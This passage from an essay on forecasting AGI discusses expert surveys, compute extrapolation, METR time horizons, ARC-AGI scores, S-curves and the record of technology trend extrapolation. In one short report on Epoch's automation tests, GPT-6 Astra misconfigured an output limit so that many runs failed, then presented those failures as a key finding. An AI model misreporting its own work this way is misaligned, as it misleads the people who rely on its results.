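Together the factors multiply to 10⁵³. Xu applied them to the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP, and got 10⁷⁶ FLOP for a single training run. That is vastly more than any estimate of the computation in the evolution of human intelligence. It is also more than ordinary computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever struck the Earth, given the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit.

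Xu knew that hardware could never improve that far. He argued that if each 5 percent of the distance takes another thousandfold increase in compute, building human-level intelligence must take enormously more compute than evolving it did. He found it more plausible that the experts' percentages will rise faster as resources grow, with most of the apparent distance covered in the last few multiplications. For example, people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's time had passed, and their brains are within a factor of ten of ours in size.

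The argument is much stronger against some survey results than others. For the 2016 veterans' figure of 142 years, Xu's method gives about 10⁴³ FLOP, which he called more arguable but still extremely high. For the overall median of 36 years, it gives only about 10²⁸ FLOP. There he worried instead that forecasters may expect AGI too soon if they extrapolate from the recent growth in compute for the largest models. That compute had been growing tenfold a year, mostly because developers were spending more, and spending cannot grow that fast for thirty years.

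### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Someone who believes the small percentages can reject the link between compute and progress, because researchers with unlimited compute might still not know how to build AGI. If progress is limited by ideas, and ideas arrive at a steady rate per decade whatever the hardware, then the growth in compute was incidental to the 5 percent, and the figure of 10⁷⁶ FLOP is no guide to what AGI requires. Evolution does not refute this, since it shows only that some process with that much computation succeeded once, not how researchers could set one up.

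The defense is coherent, but it fits poorly with one of Hanson's own hypotheses, which implies that ideas depend on compute. He had asked why algorithms improve about as fast as hardware, although large companies make the hardware and many small teams make the algorithms. The explanation he found most promising was that better hardware lets researchers try ideas that were too slow to test before. He predicted that algorithms for running many calculations in parallel would keep improving, while improvement would slow for those that run one step at a time.

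Hanson has also restated his estimate of two to four centuries in doublings of the world economy. Three centuries contain about twenty doublings at the present pace, and if the economy began to double every month, he argued, ten of those doublings would take only ten months. This assumes that AI progress depends on growth in inputs rather than on calendar time. It commits him to something like Xu's conclusion that human-level AI is many tens of tenfold increases in compute away. He could accept that, but he would then have to explain why engineers need so much more compute than evolution did.

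Xu's argument sets an upper limit on the growth in compute needed for AGI, but it does not predict when AGI will arrive. It suggests that several centuries of continued growth are unnecessary, but AGI could still take a few more tenfold increases or twenty.

### Where the experts' subfields stand now

Enough time has passed to compare some of the answers with what happened. At Mitchell's rate, analogical reasoning would have covered 8.5 percent of the distance from 1992 to 2026. One of its classic problems in 1992 was the letter-string analogy: if abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to? Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter had built a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles.

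In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, so that memorized sequences would help little. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of the easier set and 97 percent of the harder one. People in an earlier study had averaged 51.5 percent on the harder set. The weakest model scored 29.5 percent. The researchers used only one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, and they warn against treating the scores as a sign of general reasoning ability.

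Mitchell has continued to study the question as a co-author of Beger, Yi and colleagues' *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles when it received them as text, and people, who saw pictures, solved 73 percent. The team also read the rules that solvers gave for their answers. About 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, such as the numbers that stood for the colors. For people the share was about 7 percent, although roughly a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved only 6 percent, or 29 percent if it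 could write programs to analyze them.

People still did better than models from late 2025 in tests of harder analogies. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built grid puzzles around everyday things, such as ice that melts on contact with hot water or candles that burn down in front of a cake. The best model, GPT 5.2, solved 48 percent over a dozen attempts at each puzzle, while undergraduates with a single attempt averaged 58 percent.

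Changing only the scoring rule can change such figures substantially. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested freely downloadable models on ten grids per puzzle. The best model got 63 percent of the grids right, but it got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Depending on the test, AI's analogical reasoning is far below, close to or well above human level. None of these scores measures what percentage of the distance the field has covered, but together they make it seem unlikely that it has come less than a tenth of the way.

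Language processing has moved faster still. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and decide which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a humanlike character. Cardie's estimate had implied human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196. But the test measures something narrower than command of language. GPT-4o, which was given no character to play, passed as human 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the result shows only that developers can tune AI to pass a very simple version of the test, in which human judges do badly.

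Hall's estimate for computer-assisted training looks the most mistaken of the five. She had said that the field covered less than 1 percent of the distance in twenty years, a rate at which the whole distance would take more than two thousand years. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at British secondary schools, run by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, in which human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted. Of the pupils taught this way, 66.2 percent then solved new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 percent of those who had human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors who taught one-to-one over video, and found equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Exam preparation is only part of what a teacher does, but these results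 came about thirteen years after Hall gave her estimate.

Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping, also under 1 percent, has held up better, although the forecast of two thousand years derived from it has not. Dollar had told Hanson that he saw noticeable acceleration, which the formula does not account for. A robot hand trained on human demonstrations in *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) picked up and placed familiar objects in 82 percent of attempts and new ones in 77 percent. On *HandsOn* (2026), a set of fifty harder tasks in simulation, the best trained system succeeded 29.1 percent of the time, and tasks that required tools or a precise fit remained unsolved. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) raised the record to 30.6 percent in November.

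These comparisons support the expectation that the percentages would rise faster than linearly. But they come from subfields with recent tests to report, so they do not show that every field on Hanson's list has sped up as much.

### Percentages of an unknown whole

In robotics, too, how close a robot is to "human level" depends on what the term means. *RoboDojo* (2026) compares robots with experts who steer the same machines by remote control, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice. Because these experts have to work through the robot's hands, a robot could match them and still be far clumsier than a child.

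A forecaster can remove this ambiguity by defining the end point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as a total score of 100 percent across ten abilities, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, so by Hanson's kind of extrapolation the remaining 43 points should take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But both models scored zero on one ability. If that ability alone took twenty years to develop, the total score could stay at 90 percent for most of that time.

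When the end point is a guess, an expert's "percentage of the way" is a guess about how the remaining distance compares with the distance already covered. The percentage can still be informative if the expert has particular obstacles in mind. A forecaster would then learn more from a list of those obstacles, with an estimate for each, than from the single number, and could later check which had been overcome.

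Hanson himself came to trust another measure. Asked during the GPT-3 era for *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was fairly sure that it would not arrive within thirty years. His main evidence was that AI earned a tiny share of what the world pays for work, and that this share was rising very slowly. He recalled that impressive demonstrations had drawn him into the field in 1983, when he thought human-level AI must be near, and he concluded that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain." This is an equally good reason to distrust people who feel that AGI is close and experts who feel that the field has come 5 percent of the way.

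## When the trend measures only part of the goal

A progress measure can rise steadily for years and still leave out something the goal requires, just as the skiing robot's medals did not test the ability to react to an opponent. Measures of AI progress probably have similar gaps because of how researchers choose what to test.

### How tasks get onto a test

Benchmark builders need tasks they can state completely and grade consistently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level questions, requires each question to be precise and have one objectively correct answer, and it excludes questions about morality. Such rules make scores trustworthy, but they also exclude work such as deciding which research problem deserves the next two years, because experts would disagree about the grade or have to wait two years to give one.

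Tasks that are easy to grade are also easy to train on, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and developers must be able to tell which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Since testing and training both favor abilities that are easy to grade, a rising score can make a model's other abilities look better than they are.

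Tests omit other abilities because nobody has noticed that AI lacks them. Steve Newman expects researchers to discover what is missing only when they reach the limits of current methods. If a program cannot write a coherent page, people cannot tell whether it could run a project for a month. Once it can write, they see that it plans badly, and once it can plan, they may see that it cannot tell a good result from a poor one. Each obstacle hides the next, so the list of known obstacles is always incomplete, though it might be missing only one.

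Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, described a late stage of this process in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), written when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. He called the model "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thought it still fell well behind people in some important areas, but its weaknesses were no longer simple errors, and he found them harder to describe. That could mean that few weaknesses are left, or that observers can only now see the deeper ones.

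### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon shows both the strengths of a good progress measure and its blind spots. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
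2. It runs an AI system six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people need.
4. It finds the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

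Here H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length t at which the system succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 27 hours and b is 1, the system would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of 16 minutes.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The chance of success at the horizon also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% for each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

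The table gives some of METR's estimates with their 95 percent confidence intervals. The first three come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
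| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025.

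METR had to replace its tasks because models had solved most of them, and changing the tasks changes the measured trend. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

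Long tasks are a particular problem because human times for them take so much work to measure. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

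The rate of growth is more certain than the current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even an error that large matters little when growth is this fast, because the horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

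It is also unclear whether each doubling in task length represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A straight line on METR's chart shows steady growth in task length, but not necessarily in ability.

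### Extending the trend

Suppose the trend continues and a goal requires only a certain time horizon. The table applies the formula for exponential progress, starting from 27 hours. A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1 work-year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
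| 100 work-years | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

The longest of these horizons is about 1,200 times the shortest, yet AI would reach it only three years later. A forecaster could therefore predict AGI's arrival to within a few years without knowing whether it needs a horizon of a month or a century. The doubling time would matter more than the horizon required, since a return to the older doubling time would add almost four years to the wait for the longest horizon.

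Higher standards of reliability also add a limited number of doublings. With b = 1 in the logistic curve, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds two doublings, or about seven months, and requiring 99 percent adds two years. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them at 99 percent, because that would require many more very short tasks.

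This reassuring result depends on the assumption that a long enough horizon is all the goal needs. If AGI also requires an ability that task length does not capture, and researchers work on both at once, then

time left = the longer of the two waits

If AGI requires a time horizon of one work-year, the wait for that horizon is 22 months. Nobody can calculate the wait for the other ability AGI needs, because nobody measures it and so there is no trend to extend. When both abilities develop in parallel, AGI arrives in 22 months if the other ability takes one year, and in thirty years if it takes thirty. Better measurements of the time horizon would not narrow this range. The total wait could be even longer if researchers cannot start on the other ability until models can handle long projects, because the two waits would then add up.

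The trend can also make a goal look too distant. METR counts only tasks that people cannot trivially split into independent pieces, but companies complete large projects by dividing them among employees who each do much shorter tasks. AI systems with one-month horizons might do a century of work by organizing themselves in the same way. The ability that the trend does not measure might also come from the same training that lengthens horizons, or models might already have it.

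### Work that is harder to score

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. Its human testers are more like new hires or freelancers than employees who know a project well. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than most paid work. AI did worse on messier tasks, and its results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

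If other kinds of work merely lag behind software, the trend needs only a fixed correction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends at different levels in areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a thousandfold gap is a lag of only about three years.

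The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the lag is growing. He compared benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, the delay would be about 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which would make the delay longer every month. The evidence for a growing delay is weaker, because it covers only four months and because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring them directly.

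METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for one task, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure does not reflect these shortfalls, which may not be permanent. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

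Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, at 65 percent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of its experimental runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well.

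*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the test was repeated in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can therefore perform very differently on this kind of work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

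If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next. The remaining points may be harder to gain because models may have met the easier criteria first, as Hong and colleagues caution. The models did well at generating promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

AI's failure to pass any of the tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI masters them, its results will keep showing failure until very few tasks are left.

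### Easy questions that AI gets wrong

The time horizon also misses some of what makes short tasks difficult for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People typically needed about a minute for each, which is less than a thousandth of 27 hours. If human working time measured difficulty for AI in general, the best models would almost never fail these questions.

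The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Each question belonged to a family of four close variants, and a stricter standard required a model to answer all four correctly on four attempts each, for sixteen correct answers in total. Under this standard, the average for the top five fell to 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. Its single-try score was 97.8 percent, which would have led to a score of only about 70 percent under the stricter standard if its errors had been random. It scored higher because it tended to fail the same few questions every time.

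Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score under the strict standard rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worse where people did better (the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects. A trend in software tasks is therefore weak evidence of when AI will see as reliably as people do.

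However, the exam is a poor guide to how far AI is from human level. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed at least once between May and July 2026, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday questions. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try, and nobody tested whether a person would get sixteen answers in a row right. The exam shows that very capable systems still have specific weaknesses, but it cannot show whether fixing them will take one new model or many.

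### From near zero to nearly solved

The ARC-AGI series gives a better idea of how quickly such weaknesses can disappear. The AI researcher François Chollet started it in 2019 with colored-grid puzzles that were easy for people but hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, released a harder set in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

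| Test | Low score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 76% (o3, December 2024) | over 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 76% (o3, December 2024) | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 8 months |

The last score is from ARC Prize's standard setup, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored even higher, at 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9 percent for the previous version. The software blog MindStudio explains that the adapted setup keeps a model's reasoning from one step to the next, and ordinary products may do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore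 gained the last 30 points through the software around the model, without any improvement in the model itself.

This history may show that each new test measures distance that the old one missed. At the end of 2024, someone who treated the first ARC-AGI test as a scale that ended at AGI would have thought o3 was most of the way there. Five months later, the same family of models scored 3 percent on harder puzzles of the same general kind. ARC Prize has itself cautioned that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove general intelligence.

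That reading is right about the old tests, but it is easy to take too far. Test designers look for tasks that AI fails, and they will find some as long as any exist. A low score on a new test therefore shows that at least one gap remains, but not how many.

The other reading is that a near-zero score is weak evidence of how long a solution will take. Models went from 0 to 5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test in four years, and Hanson's formula would have given another 76 years for the rest. The models reached 76 percent within seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a similar jump in the strategy video game Slay the Spire. The best models could hardly win at first, but six months later they won more than 90 percent of their games at the basic difficulty.

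Simple arithmetic can produce such jumps. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time solves 0.6 percent of the puzzles, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves 60 percent. Someone who sees only the final score will miss most of the improvement in individual steps until the score rises sharply. The same arithmetic makes the final gains slow, because solving 99 percent of the puzzles requires 99.9 percent accuracy at each step.

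These examples do not show that every low score will rise quickly. GPT-3 scored zero more than four years before a model did well, and its score looked no different from the near-zero scores that models overcame in months. ARC-AGI and Slay the Spire also have clear measures of success, so developers can check each attempt and train on the results. A forecaster could reasonably expect models to do well on the next test of this kind within a year or two. Forecasters have much less history to go on for the judgment that METR and Epoch found lacking, and a model's failure to design one useful test does not show whether success will come next spring or in twenty years.

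## How long trends last and what changes them

Even a forecaster who knew the remaining distance would still have to predict the speed. Trend extrapolation assumes that a field will keep its present speed, or that the speed will keep growing at its present rate. No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, so growth at a constant rate must eventually end. It may end long before the field reaches the goal or long after.

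### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Growth that runs into a limit often follows the logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the level at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator barely matters and the formula reduces to

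y(t) ≈ K e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

This is an exponential. Early measurements determine r and the product K e^(−r t₀), but not K or t₀ separately, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint can give the same product as a high ceiling with a late one. The table shows two logistic curves that start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
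| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 |

After four years the two curves differ by less than 2 percent, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. A logistic curve falls below the exponential by about the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. Measurement errors of 10 percent can therefore hide the bend until the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and errors of a factor of two can hide it until the curve reaches half. METR's estimates for single models often have errors that large, although using a long series of models reduces the error.

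Sometimes a forecaster knows a trend's ceiling without having to infer it from the early part of the curve. No benchmark score can exceed 100 percent, for example. In an epidemic, cases grow exponentially until few people are left to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that forecasters can predict an epidemic's course from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible. That knowledge comes from understanding the process, as Tsiolkovsky's formula came from physics.

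Even if we know that progress in a field has a ceiling, we can't tell from that alone when the field will reach its goal. Progress in AI might level off well below AGI, or so far above it that the ceiling has no effect on reaching AGI.

### What keeps a trend going

A steady trend in results can depend on a steep trend in effort. The best-known example is Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They use a simple equation:

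growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year while research effort rose at about the same rate, so the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year. With the productivity of 2014 and the effort of 1971, that number would take about 36 years to double, though productivity might not have fallen so far if fewer researchers had been using up the easier ideas. Anyone who extends Moore's law into the future also assumes that chipmakers will keep hiring researchers. The trend could end without any new technical obstacle if they stop, or speed up if they hire faster.

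AI has several such inputs besides compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They combined published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better models and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds at the leading laboratories, the trend depends heavily on whether developers can keep improving their data. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP to train each model, less than a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

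A trend can also continue after the technology that started it reaches its limits. In 1939 the speed record for airplanes was 755 kilometers an hour, near the limit for propellers. Jet engines raised it almost fivefold by 1976. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine in this record, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Their S-curves, joined end to end, look like one long rise. An observer who knew only propellers would have expected the rise to end in the 1940s.

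The last of these technologies reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour, a record that has stood for fifty years. Alexander attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. Faster flight is physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 flew twice as fast in 1967, but the record covers only planes that take off under their own power. Someone extending the trend in 1976 would have predicted speeds that no such plane has reached.

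Nails had a similar history over a longer period. Daniel Sichel's *The Price of Nails since 1695* (2022) finds that their price in the United States fell about tenfold relative to other goods from the late 1700s to the middle of the twentieth century, as machines replaced blacksmiths and wire replaced cut iron, and then stopped falling. In both cases the trend lasted as long as engineers kept finding better methods, and the earlier data did not show how many were left to find.

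### How well extrapolation has worked

Despite these limits, simple extrapolation has a good record for the costs of established technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. They hid the later part of each record and tested how well six rules predicted it from the earlier part. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error typically rising by 2.5 percent a year.

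Farmer and François Lafond then worked out how large the errors should be. Their *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls by the same average amount each year plus or minus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m years and projects it τ years ahead. If the shocks have standard deviation s and are independent, then

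variance of the forecast error = s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. That mistake repeats every year, so it causes most of the error in long forecasts. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as the factor by which a forecast may be too high or too low, assuming shocks of about 15 percent a year.

| Years ahead | Estimated from 5 years | Estimated from 20 years |
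|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose a product becomes competitive at a known price, and its cost is falling by about 10 percent a year. If a forecast of its cost is off by a factor of 4.5 after twenty years, that error equals about fifteen years of progress. The predicted date could therefore be wrong by many years even if the forecaster knew exactly how far the cost had to fall and the underlying rate never changed.

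Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this model that also allowed shocks in successive years to be related. They used it to forecast 53 technologies up to twenty years ahead, and the errors had roughly the predicted distribution. However, Farmer and Lafond left out technologies without a clear trend of improvement, and people seldom keep long cost records for products that failed. The results therefore support extrapolating an existing trend, but are weaker evidence of whether a young technology will develop one.

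Extrapolation also fails when progress jumps. AI Impacts searched for inventions that moved a trend ahead by many years at once. In about a third of the trends it studied, at least one jump equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons caused such a jump in the energy released by a given weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable caused one in the speed of messages between continents. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so a third is probably too high for technology in general. Even in this sample, a given trend had about one such jump per thousand years. A forecaster who expects none in the next decade will nearly always be right, but when one does occur, the forecast will miss more than a century's worth of progress.

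In March 2025 METR published an estimate that the time horizons of AI models double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared later models with this trend and found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early, so the extrapolation was slightly too slow over its first eight months.

### Trends that people declared over too early

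Many people accept that exponential growth must end and conclude that it is about to. In one of three examples Alexander collected, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, while in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. They may have levelled off in South Korea in 2025, but not yet in Colombia or Chile. In another example, the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed additions of solar power flattening or shrinking, while the actual additions grew every year. The agency's main scenarios show what would follow from governments' stated policies and are not meant as forecasts, but many readers used them that way, and they were wrong in the same direction for years.

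The third example comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the midpoint at June 6, 2025, so on this curve AI was already more than halfway to its ceiling. METR had also considered an S-curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

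Much of the difference comes from how each team measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10 percent error the same weight for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counted equally for a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a horizon of a few seconds. As a result, the newest models almost entirely determined the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not design its curve to minimize that error.

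A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the fitted midpoint, and METR estimated its horizon at the time to be 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve had to level off below about four and a half hours. In February 2026, the month of the paper, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. METR's new tasks had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that its true horizon could have been below seven hours, but the 27 hours that METR reported in November leaves little doubt that the curve was wrong.

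Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One ability comes from pretraining the base model, and the other from later training in step-by-step reasoning. They also analyze the general case of k technologies whose S-curves multiply. While all k are in the early part of their S-curves, each grows as e^t and the product grows as e^(kt). After j of them have levelled off, the product grows only as e^((k−j)t), and it stops growing when all k have levelled off. A new technology adds another factor and can keep the product rising.

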